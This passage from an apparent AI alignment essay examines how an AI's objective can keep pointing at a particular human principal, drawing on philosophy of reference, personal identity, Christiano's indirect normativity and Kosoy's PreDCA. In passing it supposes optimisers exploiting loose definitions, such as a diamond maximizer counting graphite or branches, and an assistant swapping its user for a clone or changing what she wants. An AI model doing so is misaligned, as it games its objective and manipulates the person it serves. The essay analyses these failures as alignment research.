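Kaplan also listed ways pointing can fail. You may be pointing at a hallucination, at a flower you take for a man in disguise, or at two intertwined vines when you say "that vine". These are the same failures as no match, wrong match and several matches. They are easier to deal with here because they happen at the moment of pointing, when the engineers can walk over to the chair and look.

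Kaplan called his idea a picture and not a theory. A sentence may in some sense contain Alice, but a computer's memory can't, so an assistant has to store something that stands for her, such as a label or a record of her face. It is not obvious what connects that stand-in to Alice.

### What else is in the chair

When the engineers point their camera at Alice at noon, it also captures her body, the front half of that body, the head of the accounts department and a single moment in her life. The name "Alice" could refer to any of these. If it refers to the head of accounts, the assistant will serve her successor when she retires. If it refers to the woman as she was at noon, the assistant may spend the next forty years pursuing what she wanted then, even after her wants have changed.

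Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as". In *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, Jutronić (2019) recounts how Devitt and Kim Sterelny illustrated it with a cat named Nana. Whoever names Nana may see only part of her, perhaps as she peers around a corner. The namer has causal contact only with that part at that time, so something else must make "Nana" the name of the whole cat for her whole life. General terms have a similar problem. The first horse that anybody called a horse was also a mammal and a vertebrate, but "horse" doesn't refer to all vertebrates.

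Devitt and Sterelny tentatively answered that the namer must think of the thing under some general category, such as "animal" or "material object". They were unhappy that this brings description back into the causal theory. Devitt later wondered whether the problem belonged to psychology instead of philosophy.

Jutronić describes an attempt by Richard Miller to do without the category. Miller proposes that a name attaches to whatever the namer learned to recognise in the encounter. On this view, somebody who meets George learns to recognise George, not momentary stages of George. Jutronić objects that somebody who meets a kangaroo also meets a marsupial, and the causal story doesn't determine which of the two they learn to recognise. The same problem arises with image classifiers. If Alice is the only person who ever sits at a certain desk, a classifier trained on pictures of her there may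 learn to recognise either her face or the desk.

In *Is There a "Qua Problem" for a Purely Causal Account of Reference Grounding?* (2021), Max Deutsch argues that the qua problem is an illusion. If hot acid breaks a glass beaker, it does so because it is hot, not because it is acidic. Deutsch thinks the cause of an act of naming likewise has one relevant property. When Adam first says "elephant", he says it because the thing in front of him is an elephant, not because it is loud.

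Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that whether the beaker broke also depended on its shape, the thickness of the glass and the pressure in the room. An effect can depend on many properties, which is harmless for beakers because nobody needs there to be only one, but a name needs one referent. This seems right, and the problem is worse for Alice, because Deutsch's argument is about kinds, and with a newborn kitten there are further candidate referents, such as the kitten minus its hair.

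So premise 1 is partly right, because the engineers' pointer has to include a category such as "person". But this category has to do much less than the physical descriptions did. It only has to select one of the few things that were in the chair, since the pointing has already distinguished Alice from eight billion other people.

The category may not even have to be correct. Kripke discussed a similar proposal by Peter Geach, who held that anybody who names Nixon by pointing must add "that man", so that nobody thinks the name refers to Nixon's nose. Kripke replied that the added category could turn out to be wrong. The people who named Hesperus thought it was a star, but it is the planet Venus. If Lot had named his guests, whom he took for men, the names would still have referred to them even though they were angels.

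### When the old word fits two things, or none

The word "mass" is a harder case because its users were in contact with the right part of the world all along. In Newton's physics, an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same for every observer. Relativity has no quantity that satisfies both conditions. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but grows with speed. Proper mass is the same for everybody but gives the wrong momentum. For an object with a proper mass of one kilogram moving at 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is

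1 / √(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25 kilograms.

At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two quantities differ by only about five parts in a billion.

Hartry Field discussed this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the Newtonians' word did not definitely refer to either quantity but partially referred to both. Going back to the baptism does not settle which quantity the word referred to, because anybody who weighed a stone was equally in contact with both.

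Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, concluded more generally from scientific revolutions that some statements of an older theory cannot be expressed in any language adequate to its successor. Defenders of the causal theory can accept this, because two theories can be about the same thing even if neither translates into the other. Raatikainen notes that some philosophers of science welcomed this answer but many others were critical. Field's example gives one reason for caution, because the two theories in it do not seem to refer to the same thing.

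"Alice" could be ambiguous in the same way. The engineers may use it for a living body and also for a mind with certain memories and wishes. They have no reason to separate the two while Alice is in the chair at noon, just as Newton had no reason to separate two kinds of mass. But severe dementia can leave the body alive without those memories and wishes, and a powerful AI could also separate the two. A physicist who discovers an ambiguity can calculate with both quantities, but an assistant that discovers two candidates for Alice may be unable to satisfy both.

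Other words, such as "soul", have no clear successor. An eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat might ask whether animals have souls. If the answer is no, because nothing in an animal survives its death, he may conclude that he can treat animals as he likes. If the answer is yes, because animals can suffer, it addresses the question he probably cares about, but he may also conclude that animals go to heaven. Someone could explain modern ideas about consciousness and moral status to him instead, but those might look just as confused to somebody living in 2300.

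The word "soul" seems to lack a baptism that could settle this, since nobody pointed to a soul and named it. One could insist that the word refers to whatever originally caused people to talk about souls, but then almost any word would refer to something. Hao reports this as a standard complaint against the causal theory in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*. Critics say the theory makes reference too easy and cannot explain how a word fails to refer. An assistant whose pointer to Alice worked this way would be dangerous, because it would always find somebody to serve. It ought to be able to find nobody if Alice has died or never existed.

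It can be unclear whether a discovery shows that something does not exist or only corrects our idea of it. Papineau (1996) discusses the argument that there are no beliefs if the brain turns out to be a certain kind of network, because beliefs would need an internal structure that such a network lacks. This conclusion follows only if the definition of "belief" includes that structure. The philosopher Stephen Stich, who helped make the argument, later became more cautious about it because of doubts about what "belief" means.

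The assistant's objective is "do what Alice wants", and "wants" is much more like "belief" than like "Alice", because nobody can fix its meaning by pointing at something. Even if "Alice" still refers to the same person after a scientific revolution, "wants" might not keep its meaning.

### A symbol inside a machine

These accounts describe how people use words, and an AI's objective may not work like a word. Hans Kamp's *The Links of Causal Chains* examines how a person who has command of a name passes it on to someone who doesn't. Kripke held that the receiver must intend to keep the reference, but he took this intention for granted. If a program has no such intention, its label "Alice" may be more like the name "Napoleon" given to a pet aardvark than like the same name used for the emperor.

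Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he could rely on experts who knew the difference. An AI that learned its words from people and defers to them when in doubt might be able to refer to things in the same way.

But referring to Alice is a small part of serving her. Kripke imagined a mathematician's wife who overhears her husband muttering the name "Nancy" and wonders whether Nancy is a woman or a Lie group, a kind of mathematical object. Kripke thought that the name still had a definite referent when she used it. An assistant in her position would refer to the right principal without knowing whether that principal was capable of wanting anything.

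A version of Twin Earth makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose the engineers install identical assistants in the houses of two twins, Alice and Beth, who look so alike that both machines store exactly the same record of a face. The first machine's record is of Alice and the second's is of Beth, because of where each record came from. If somebody swaps the machines one night, the first machine's record is still of Alice, by Kripke's and Putnam's reasoning. But in the morning that machine will make breakfast for Beth, because what happens inside it depends on what the record contains, not on where it came from.

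What the machine does next depends on how the engineers wrote its objective. If the objective is to serve whoever matches the record, the machine is right to serve Beth. If the objective is to serve the woman from whom the record came, the machine has mistaken Beth for Alice, and learning about the swap would help it meet its objective. In the second case, the machine treats the record as evidence about who Alice is. Putnam similarly regarded practical tests for water as ways of pointing out a standard, not as definitions.

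Premise 1 is therefore true of the first machine and much less true of the second. The philosophy of names doesn't explain how to build the second, but it shows that matching a stored description is not the only possible goal. Researchers have made some formal proposals for writing the causal link into the objective.

### Counting diamonds and keeping track of Alice

Putnam's account secures the reference of "diamond" and Kripke's secures that of "Alice", but the two goals require different things of their pointers. A diamond maximizer has to classify all the matter it can reach, and some of it will be hard to classify. Lonsdaleite, a rare mineral found in some meteorites, also consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others, but in a different arrangement. It satisfies Yudkowsky's definition, although mineralogists don't call it ordinary diamond.

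The maximizer also has a reason to look for such cases, because it gets credit for every atom its rule counts as diamond. If the rule accepts something easier to make than diamond, the maximizer will make only that. A borderline case that hardly matters to a jeweller can therefore determine everything the maximizer makes. The early version of Yudkowsky's definition, for example, would have produced a universe full of graphite.

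An assistant that serves Alice has no reason to count Beth as a partial Alice or to build a second Alice, because its objective is to do what Alice wants, not to increase the number of women who count as her. It also doesn't need to classify every object in the universe. Most things, including every star and almost every living creature, are so obviously not Alice that any sensible category will exclude them. The remaining cases are mostly about Alice herself, such as what to do if she falls into a coma.

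This removes the reward for broadening the category, but an assistant may still gain by replacing Alice with a clone who is easier to satisfy. A name in Kripke's sense would exclude the clone, because the clone was not in the chair, but it would not stop the assistant from changing what Alice wants.

Mistakes also have different consequences in the two cases. About one carbon atom in a trillion in the air is carbon-14, so a maximizer that wrongly excluded carbon-14 would make almost as much diamond as a perfect one. Accepting graphite would be a disaster, but many small errors in the definition would reduce the amount of diamond only slightly. With Alice, almost any error about which person to serve is a large one. Beth has most of Alice's genes and may share many of her opinions, but serving Beth does not amount to doing most of what Alice wants, and an assistant that serves Beth will take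 her side when the sisters disagree about who should inherit their mother's house.

Suppose the maximizer misclassifies one atom in a hundred at random, with no easily made substitute to exploit. It still gets 99% of its diamonds. But if the assistant's pointer has a 1% chance of picking out Alice's sister Beth, that is a 1% chance of Alice having no assistant while a very capable one works for Beth.

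## What a change in physics does to the identity of a person

Premise 2 of the argument against naming a principal is that the AI will move to an ontology in which the terms that pick her out are not basic. This is very likely correct, because people have never been basic entities in any theory of physics. But people who learned Newton's physics could still recognise their friends. The premise supports the argument only if learning new physics disrupts the concept of a person, and there is a good argument that it doesn't.

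### People as patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a test for whether a pattern is real. A picture of ten rows of ninety dots, printed as alternating black and white bars, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. A rule such as "bars ten dots wide, starting with black" takes far fewer, and the sender can list any smudged dots as exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024, so nine smudges add only 90 bits. For Dennett, the bars are real because a description that uses them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of it. With enough smudges, listing the exceptions cancels the saving, and the bars are no longer real by this test.

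A pattern can also move and change its parts. Dennett's example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off at each tick depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. The squares stay in place, but an arrangement of five lit squares called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four ticks, so it looks like an object crawling across the board. It is still the same glider after twelve ticks, when it occupies none of the squares it started in.

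The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2002), in *Everett and Structure*, applied the idea to animals. Deriving a tiger's hunting behaviour from the molecules of the tiger and its surroundings would mean solving about 10^35 equations at once. Zoologists instead talk about tigers, deer and grass, accepting that they will sometimes be wrong so that they can explain far more. Wallace's slogan is "A tiger is any pattern which behaves as a tiger." He argues that tigers are real because theories that include them predict and explain so well. Those theories depend on tigers eating meat and having certain strengths and weaknesses, but not on what tigers consist of.

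On this view, Alice's friends use her name for someone who laughs at certain jokes and can't stand coriander. Atoms were never part of what the name meant, so none of this changes when physicists replace atoms with fields in their theories. Wallace thinks electrons and quarks are patterns in quantum fields, so they are no more basic than Alice is. *Many Worlds?* (2014) stresses that the argument doesn't depend on the details of quantum theory, so it should also hold if that theory is replaced.

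Even the atoms-only agent could keep track of Alice if it thought of her as a pattern. She would still have the same jokes and the same dislike of coriander after the agent came to believe that the world was inside a giant computer. The agent's programmers could have defined carbon as a pattern too.

Some philosophers of physics doubt that usefulness is enough to make a pattern real. *The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) compares everyday objects to a large checkerboard that shows up, more or less clearly, in a field of small black and white squares. The checkerboard is useful for predicting the small squares if some errors are acceptable. But a fundamental theory should allow no errors, so it will have to describe a deeper level and leave the checkerboard out.

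Dennett could reply that his test doesn't require anyone to tolerate errors, since the rule plus its exceptions describes the picture perfectly and is still shorter than the list of dots. The objection has some force for an agent with unlimited computing power, which could predict Alice field by field without using the concept of a person, but an AI with limited computing power can't do that. In Dennett's example, you can easily predict that somebody will duck when you throw a brick at them, but it would be hopeless to try by tracing photons and neurotransmitters.

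Another objection comes from versions of quantum mechanics in which the quantum state keeps collapsing towards a single outcome. The collapse leaves faint traces of the other outcomes, and because these traces also contain patterns, the pattern view seems to imply faint extra cats and people. *Four Tails Problems for Dynamical Collapse Theories* (2015) discusses a reply by the philosopher Peter Lewis, who holds that everyday objects require a particular kind of microscopic structure, which the faint traces lack. The paper disputes that this solves the problem. If Lewis is right, what Alice is does depend on physics, but his rule would remove only the faint extras and keep the Alice in the chair, so the assistant would go on serving the same woman.

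### Too many collections of particles

Even if Alice is a pattern, some particles must make her up at any moment, and it is unclear which ones. The philosopher Peter Unger raised this problem in 1980, using clouds as an example. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets could equally well be the cloud. Either all of them count and there are millions of clouds, or none do and there are no clouds. The same problem applies to people, who are always shedding skin and losing water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, Unger at first chose the second answer, that there are no such things.

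David Lewis's *Many, but almost one*, first published in 1993, describes a shedding cat named Tibbles. A thousand of its hairs are so loose that it is unclear whether they are still part of it. Each hair may or may not count as part of the cat, which gives 2^1000, or about 10^301, candidates for being Tibbles. Alice has far more than a thousand loose skin cells, so hers looks like a case of several matches on an enormous scale, and learning about particles seems to have caused it. Lewis suspects that as children we all assumed that things have sharp edges.

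Lewis's first solution is that nobody has decided which candidate "Tibbles" names, and nobody needs to. We can assert a sentence if it is true whichever candidate we pick, so we can assert "There is one cat on the mat" because every way of deciding picks exactly one. His second solution is that the candidates overlap so much that they are almost identical, and in everyday life we count almost identical things as one. He keeps both solutions because the second doesn't cover every case. If it is unclear whether Fred's house includes the attached garage, the two candidates are too different to be almost identical, yet Fred has only one house.

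The first solution also works as a rule for the assistant, which can do whatever Alice wants on every way of drawing her boundary. All the candidates share one brain, so they all want coffee at the same time. According to the encyclopedia, Hud Hudson worries that if millions of overlapping people must all raise their arms together, at most one of them can be acting freely. For the assistant, this agreement is useful because the candidates never give it conflicting orders. But it shouldn't give each candidate a vote when it serves a whole household. Someone with peeling sunburn would outvote everyone else, because each loose flake of skin adds more ways to draw that person's boundary.

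When Unger later returned to the problem, he no longer denied his own existence. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, he accepts that billions of overlapping bodies digest the same piece of chocolate, but finds it incredible that billions of people taste it. He finds it even harder to believe that billions of people are choosing. Suppose he decides to imagine a horse, a cat or a dog, with no strong preference among them. If billions of people in his chair are each making a real choice, it would be strange for all of them to choose the dog. Unger thinks such puzzles give us some reason to take seriously the idea that the mind is not physical. A materialist can answer that the candidates share practically every neuron, so they share a single choice. On either view, Alice gives one order and the assistant can follow it.

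### Two theories of what Alice is

Changes to Alice's brain or mind are harder to handle than loose skin, because philosophers disagree about what she is. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, describes two popular answers. One is animalism, which holds that Alice is a human organism. Some animalists don't require the organism to be alive, so for them her corpse is still Alice.

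On the psychological approach, Alice is a mind or self, and she lasts as long as her mental life continues in the right way, a condition philosophers call psychological continuity. Defenders of this approach disagree about which mental states matter (memories, intentions, character), how many must carry over from one day to the next, and whether they must stay in the same brain.

In ordinary life, animalism and the psychological approach identify the same woman as Alice, so the engineers can build the assistant without choosing between them. Several changes to Alice would force them to choose. For example, if machines kept her body alive after she had permanently lost all mental life, she would still exist according to animalists but not according to the psychological approach.

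Suppose doctors replace Alice's failing body parts one at a time, starting with a hip and ending years later with her neurons. Each neuron's electronic substitute does the same job as the original cell. If her memories and habits never change, an assistant that identifies Alice by psychological continuity will find one match throughout.

Animalists can accept the new hip. Sauchelli cites an account on which an organism needs no permanent parts, as long as enough of its internal organisation continues. But a machine without a single living cell is hardly an organism, so an animalist's pointer eventually stops matching anything, though perhaps at no exact stage. Wallace makes the same point about vibrations in crystals that physicists treat as particles. Treating them this way is useless if they fade too quickly, but it would be a mistake to ask for the precise cut-off. An assistant with an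 all-or-nothing pointer would still stop obeying Alice when one particular neuron was replaced.

Suppose a machine scans Alice and builds a second body beside her, with the same memories. Under quantum mechanics, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state exactly. But small errors don't destroy a pattern. As Wallace says, a tiger that loses a hair is still the same tiger. So the copy would not have to be exact.

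For an animalist, only one woman matches the pointer, because one of these organisms is decades old and the other has existed for a minute. The psychological approach gives the same answer if the memories must stay in the same brain. If any reliable causal chain will do, both women match. An assistant that checks faces and security questions will take orders from the copy when the original goes out for a walk, even though the copy is the wrong match under animalism and the same-brain version of the psychological approach.

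In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons who divide a brain and put each half into a different body. He assumed that either half could support a full mental life. If the surgeons did this to Alice, two women would wake up, each remembering Alice's childhood and intending to finish the book on Alice's bedside table.

An animalist would probably say that neither woman is Alice, since the surgeons left the rest of her organism behind. The pointer has no match if that organism dies, and if machines keep it breathing, the match can't want anything. Both women fit the psychological approach, but they can't both be Alice, because they are two people and she was one. Some defenders of that approach therefore add that psychological continuity preserves identity only when it doesn't branch. Under that rule the pointer has no match either, and the rule oddly implies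 that Alice would have survived if the surgeons had destroyed one of the halves.

Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival, and that a person facing the operation could regard it as about as good as living on. That conclusion may comfort Alice, but her assistant still has to decide which woman should get the keys to the house.

To relieve severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of patients' brains. Unger describes a simplified version of the experiments that followed. A patient reaches behind a screen and holds a cube in her right hand and a sphere in her left. She then writes down what she felt, using both hands at once. Her right hand writes "cube" while her left writes "sphere", without any sign of hesitation or conflict. Whether such a patient has one mind or two is still disputed, but an assistant that took written orders from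 her this way would have received two different orders.

**An uploaded copy.** Suppose technicians scan Alice's brain and run a detailed simulation of it on a computer. If the scan destroys her brain, an animalist's pointer has no match, because a program is not an organism. Someone who accepts psychological continuity may say that Alice has survived, provided functionalism is true, which Wallace summarizes as the claim that "it doesn't matter what a brain is made of, only how it works." If functionalism is false, the program might talk exactly like Alice without wanting anything, and the assistant would have a wrong match that no conversation could reveal. If the scan leaves her brain intact, there are two candidates, as with the duplicate, but anyone with enough computers could also run a thousand copies of the program.

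The last case, branching, comes from physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, a measurement with two possible outcomes has both, each in its own branch of reality. In the standard example, a device releases poison into a cat's box if a certain atom decays. Wallace argues that the quantum state afterwards contains two patterns, one that behaves like a living cat and one that behaves like a dead cat. *Many Worlds?* compares this to a harbour in which one wave travels north and another travels west through the same water.

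If Alice reads the result of such a measurement, two women exist afterwards, and each has developed continuously from the Alice who walked up to the instrument. Wallace likens this to Parfit's division. But animalism no longer gives a different answer from psychological continuity, because Alice's organism has branched along with her mind, so both women meet each theory's criterion for being Alice.

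Of these cases, quantum branching duplicates people on the largest scale, but it causes the assistant almost no trouble. The branches barely affect each other, so the two Alices never meet or dispute who owns what. The assistant branches too, and each copy finds exactly one Alice, so an objective of serving the Alice within reach works as well after the split as before. According to Wallace, the split is so much faster than any process in the brain that nobody could feel it.

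Branching would be a bigger problem for the diamond maximizer. Wallace points out that a cat's branching does not increase the mass of the universe, because mass doesn't add up across branches, just as a cat's weight in the morning doesn't add to its weight in the afternoon. A maximizer that missed this and counted the diamonds in every branch equally would seem to gain another diamond whenever anybody measured an atom next to one, so it might measure atoms instead of making diamonds.

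### Two diamonds and two Alices

Within a single branch, a second diamond adds to the amount of diamond, regardless of which one came first. Diamonds also have no preferences, so they can't conflict over what the maximizer should do next.

Two Alices can give conflicting orders. Suppose the duplicating machine runs at noon and Alice has 10,000 euros in savings. A minute later, both women would answer nearly any question about the money the same way. By evening, one has noticed a leak and wants to spend it all on the roof, while the other has run into an old friend and wants to spend it on a sailing trip. The instruction "Do what Alice wants" no longer determines what an assistant should do with the money, even if the assistant knows everything about both women.

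Lewis's treatment of the loose hairs helps for a while, since the assistant can still do whatever both candidates want. This rule works indefinitely when the candidates differ only by some skin cells, because the cells don't affect what a person wants. But the two women diverge as soon as they see different things, and the assistant can do less and less without taking sides. Splitting the savings equally isn't neutral either, because an Alice who expects equal shares can increase her influence by making more copies that agree with her.

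On the pattern view, Alice does not depend on atoms, which protects her against new physics but also makes it possible to copy her. If she were a particular set of atoms, there could be no second Alice, but she would not survive her metabolism replacing them. The pattern view therefore needs a rule to tell one Alice from another, and Wallace offers only a rough one. Under his rule, a later pattern is the same as an earlier one if the earlier largely caused it and a continuous series of gradually changing patterns connects them. He adds that this notion is approximate and sometimes breaks down, and it does so in the cases where the assistant most needs an answer.

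### When "person" comes apart

Yudkowsky's example of the chimpanzee shows why more knowledge would not supply the missing rule. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than ours. It can plan and may feel empathy, but it can't build sentences inside sentences as human speakers do. Even if scientists settled every factual question of this kind, we would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefines "person" as a list of brain regions has made that decision, perhaps without noticing, because the list either includes the chimpanzee or leaves it out.

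The same can happen to "Alice". A program could be trained on thirty years of her letters and messages. It has her opinions and turns of phrase and predicts her choices well, but perhaps it feels nothing. If she dies, should the assistant take instructions from it? Two engineers could agree on every fact about the program and still answer differently, because one cares about completing Alice's plans and the other cares about somebody who can enjoy the results.

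This also suggests that the engineers can choose between animalism and psychological continuity by asking what the assistant is for, without waiting for philosophers to settle the debate. If its job is to feed, wash and medicate Alice, it should probably follow the organism, including through a coma. An assistant that manages her investments has more reason to follow her memories and intentions. In either case, the engineer would be deciding what to value, not discovering what Alice really is.

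Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, asked how people cope when their own concepts turn out not to fit the world. The essay begins with a household robot that collects spare change. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture, people and pets, and its goals refer to these. A prankster upgrades the model to one based on modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input, which the new model doesn't provide, so the robot crashes.

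Dai thinks that people have a model similar to the robot's old one, whose basic items are the self, other people and "dumb matter". In this model, pain is something like a label attached to a person. When people learn physics, they keep the old model and consult physics for particular purposes, such as building a bridge, rather than translating their values into statements about particles. One reader commented that learning apples are made of atoms had not made them harder to eat. Dai calls the arrangement "rather clever" because nobody has to work out which movements of particles amount to pain, or to oneself.

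But Dai doubts that it will keep working in a future where people have huge numbers of copies, run on unfamiliar hardware or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. Another commenter expected uploading to cause such crises, for instance for someone who wants to give everyone's views equal weight.

### Physics or the technology of minds?

For an AI that serves a particular person, the dangerous changes seem to come more from the science and technology of minds than from physics. If matter turns out to be made of fields, or the universe turns out to branch, each assistant still has one woman to serve. But if her brain is divided, or she is duplicated or uploaded, her assistant may have no one to serve, or two women who disagree.

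The failures also begin at different points. The diamond maximizer went wrong because it learned something, although the diamonds themselves had not changed. Alice's assistant can learn about dividing brains and continue to serve her without difficulty until a surgeon actually performs the operation. Most of these failures therefore come from changes in the world, whereas premise 2 attributes them to a change in the AI's model of the world.

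The best objection to this conclusion draws on Dai's own account. People's concept of a person has survived several revolutions in physics, but if Dai is right, it survived because people never tried to rebuild it out of particles. An AI, unlike any human so far, might move its entire model to a new physics. The pattern view implies that Alice would still exist in the world the new model describes, but not that the AI's objective could still refer to her.

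Wallace's *Decoherence and Ontology* (2011) gives the objection some support. He writes that no algorithm can determine which higher-level patterns to look for in a complex system, and that we discover a lump of matter has desires when it occurs to us to interpret it that way and the interpretation works. Dennett makes a similar point with a Game of Life arrangement of about ten trillion squares that plays chess against itself. Someone who suspected this could predict its future by thinking about good chess moves, while anyone else would see only flickering dots. If an objective refers to an item labelled "Alice" in the old model, and the new model lists only the values of fields, then nothing in the new model matches that reference, and the change in physics alone has made the objective fail.

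How serious this is depends on what happens to the old model. The prankster threw away the robot's old model. An AI that has to predict what Alice will say at breakfast can't do that, because calculating her answer from quantum fields would take far more computing power than it has. It will need some internal representation of her, whatever it believes about physics. But as with diamonds, an objective attached to that representation can stop referring to Alice when the AI reorganises its model, even if the AI still predicts her perfectly well.

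## Finding the human by causal connection to the AI

Several researchers have tried to write objectives that identify Alice by her causal relation to the AI, for example as the person who wrote its code or typed its first instructions. The AI then has to work out who that person is, using whatever theory of the world it currently holds. These objectives mention neither the AI's internal representation of Alice nor what she consists of.

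Yudkowsky suggested something like this for identifying the programmers. Even an AI whose model of physics no longer includes atoms can look for the agents that caused its own code. The code is a good starting point because the AI still has it after any change to that model.

The AI's code has many causes, including the programmer's typing, the programmer's mother, the factory that made the keyboard, and the colleague who explained a bug. Limiting the search to agents rules out the factory but not the mother or the colleague. It also requires a definition of "agent" that works whether the universe is made of atoms, fields, or something physicists have not yet proposed.

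### The shortest program that types like Alice

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, identified a person by the information that goes in and the behaviour that comes out. Suppose Alice spends a month alone in a room with a terminal, and a recorder stores everything the terminal shows her and everything she types. Many programs would type exactly the same things if they received the same inputs. Christiano's definition picks the simplest of them, which here means the shortest. If the inputs are *x*₁, *x*₂, … and her replies are *y*₁, *y*₂, …, then Alice is

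the shortest program *p* such that *p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i*.

The AI's goal then refers to what this program would conclude in favourable surroundings, with a computer to help it think. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the box the "crypt". Christiano didn't regard the scheme as an adequate way to control an AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

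The definition doesn't mention cells or genes, and it distinguishes Alice from Beth as soon as one of them types something the other wouldn't have. One worry was that minds are fragile. If you flip random bits in a computer, it stops doing anything useful, and a slightly wrong model of a brain may be just as useless. Christiano answered that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a wrong model soon makes a prediction that contradicts the record, so it can be ruled out.

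A month of typing contains very little information, however. A million characters come to about eight million bits, whereas a human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. A direct description of Alice's brain would be far longer than a list of everything she typed, so the shortest program that fits the record won't be a direct description. It might be a shallow imitation that fails on unusual questions, in which case recording much more about her would help. It might instead specify her brain indirectly, and then more data may not help.

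### Which programs a universe runs

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), which looks for the person in the universe itself instead of in a record. It relies on Kosoy and Appel's theory of agents in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, where each hypothesis describes both the physical universe and the outputs of various programs. One hypothesis can describe the universe in terms of atoms and another in terms of fields, but the programs stay the same. The theory also treats a person as a program, which takes in everything she has experienced so far and returns what she does next.

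The AI needs a way to tell which programs a given universe is running. Kosoy explained a test for this in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The test compares what the physical universe would look like if a program output 0 with what it would look like if the program output 1. If the universe looks the same either way, it isn't running the program, or at least nobody can be sure that it is. If the two versions have nothing in common, the universe is running the program.

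The probability that a universe runs a program can also be between 0 and 1. For example, a program might control an unreliable lamp that has a 90% chance of being on if the program outputs 1 and a 30% chance if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 30 percentage points for "on" and 10 for "off", for a total of 40%. The remaining 60% is the probability that the universe runs the program.

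*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later article on the theory, uses the example of 7 × 9. If somebody has typed that into a working calculator, or laid out 63 tiles in seven rows of nine, then the physical facts depend on the answer and the universe has computed it. The mathematical step that extracts this information is called the bridge transform. Let Γ be the set of all conceivable combinations of program outputs, most of them wrong, and let Φ be the set of possible physical universes. The transform takes a belief about Γ × Φ and returns a belief about

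Γ × 2^Γ × Φ,

where each element of 2^Γ is a set of combinations that the physical facts leave open. If 7 × 9 is 63 in every combination in the set, the universe has computed 7 × 9.

The AI also finds itself this way, by searching each universe for its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it considers what its code would do on seeing one. If the universe would differ depending on whether the code responds by raising the left arm or the right arm, then the code is running somewhere in that universe with a red room as input.

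This is a real advance on the atoms-only agent, whose definition of carbon worked in only one kind of universe. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the same framework to quantum mechanics, the discovery that made that agent's definition fail, though it describes the framework as still somewhat tentative. If the approach works, nobody has to translate the definition of "Alice" from one physics to another, because it doesn't use the terms of either.

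This approach assumes that a person is a program. If that is false, the AI could find Alice's program running where nobody is conscious. The theory also doesn't count how many copies of a program are running. Kosoy told Filan that the number is not well defined, since a computer with thicker wires doesn't contain more copies of its software. Two duplicates of Alice therefore count as one until they see different things, which is also when their orders to the AI start to conflict.

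### Who could have stopped the AI

Once the AI knows which agents a universe contains, it looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from running. More exactly, agent *B* is a precursor in universe Θ if *B* has some policy σ (a rule for responding to what it observes) such that supposing "*B* follows σ" in Θ implies that the AI's source code does not run. *B* counts as a precursor however unlikely it was to follow σ.

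Suppose a programmer finishes the assistant and goes home. The next morning, Alice starts it alone. Her mother has never seen the machine. A week later, a customer asks it to order a sofa.

All four people are precursors. The programmer could have written something else, and Alice could have left the power off. Alice's mother could have raised her on a remote island. The customer, if she was already alive, could have burned down the building, even though she had never heard of the assistant. Alice's cat is a precursor because it could have chewed through the power cable, and so are distant aliens who could have invaded in time. The test excludes only those who come too late, such as a child whose parents will meet through the assistant.

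The definition has trouble when a hypothesis makes it certain that the programmer wrote the assistant, which should be the clearest case. Supposing that the programmer did not write it then contradicts the hypothesis, which leaves no consequences to examine. Kosoy's counterfactuals work only where a hypothesis leaves the agent's behaviour open. Her framework allows for this because it uses sets of probability distributions, so a hypothesis need not give every event a single probability. To fix the problem, she suggests also examining coarser versions of the hypothesis that leave the programmer's choice open.

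A classifier then sorts the detected precursors. It should recognise humans as benign, mark animals and earlier AIs as irrelevant, and treat anything else as malign. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. The evidence would include an agent's intelligence, its computing power, and perhaps how well it fits a rough model of the human brain. Kosoy said she had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because it requires knowledge from outside computer science.

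In the first version of PreDCA, the AI serves a combination of what all the human precursors want. These precursors include the programmer, Alice, her mother and the customer, along with every human who lived before them. This may be a reasonable goal for some purposes, but it does not single out Alice as the person to serve.

### The nearest precursor

To single out one user, Kosoy proposed measuring how tightly each agent is connected to the AI. Let the AI choose an action *A* at random, and let *O* be what a person observes afterwards. The mutual information between them is

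*I*(*A*; *O*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *O*),

where *H*(*A*) is the average number of bits it takes to specify the action, and *H*(*A* | *O*) is the number still missing for somebody who knows *O*.

For example, suppose the assistant prints eight characters chosen at random from an alphabet of 64, which takes 8 × 6 = 48 bits to specify. Alice reads them all, so within seconds the mutual information between her and the output is 48 bits. That evening she tells her mother on the phone that the machine printed nonsense beginning with K, which conveys 6 bits. The next morning the programmer finds all 48 bits in a log.

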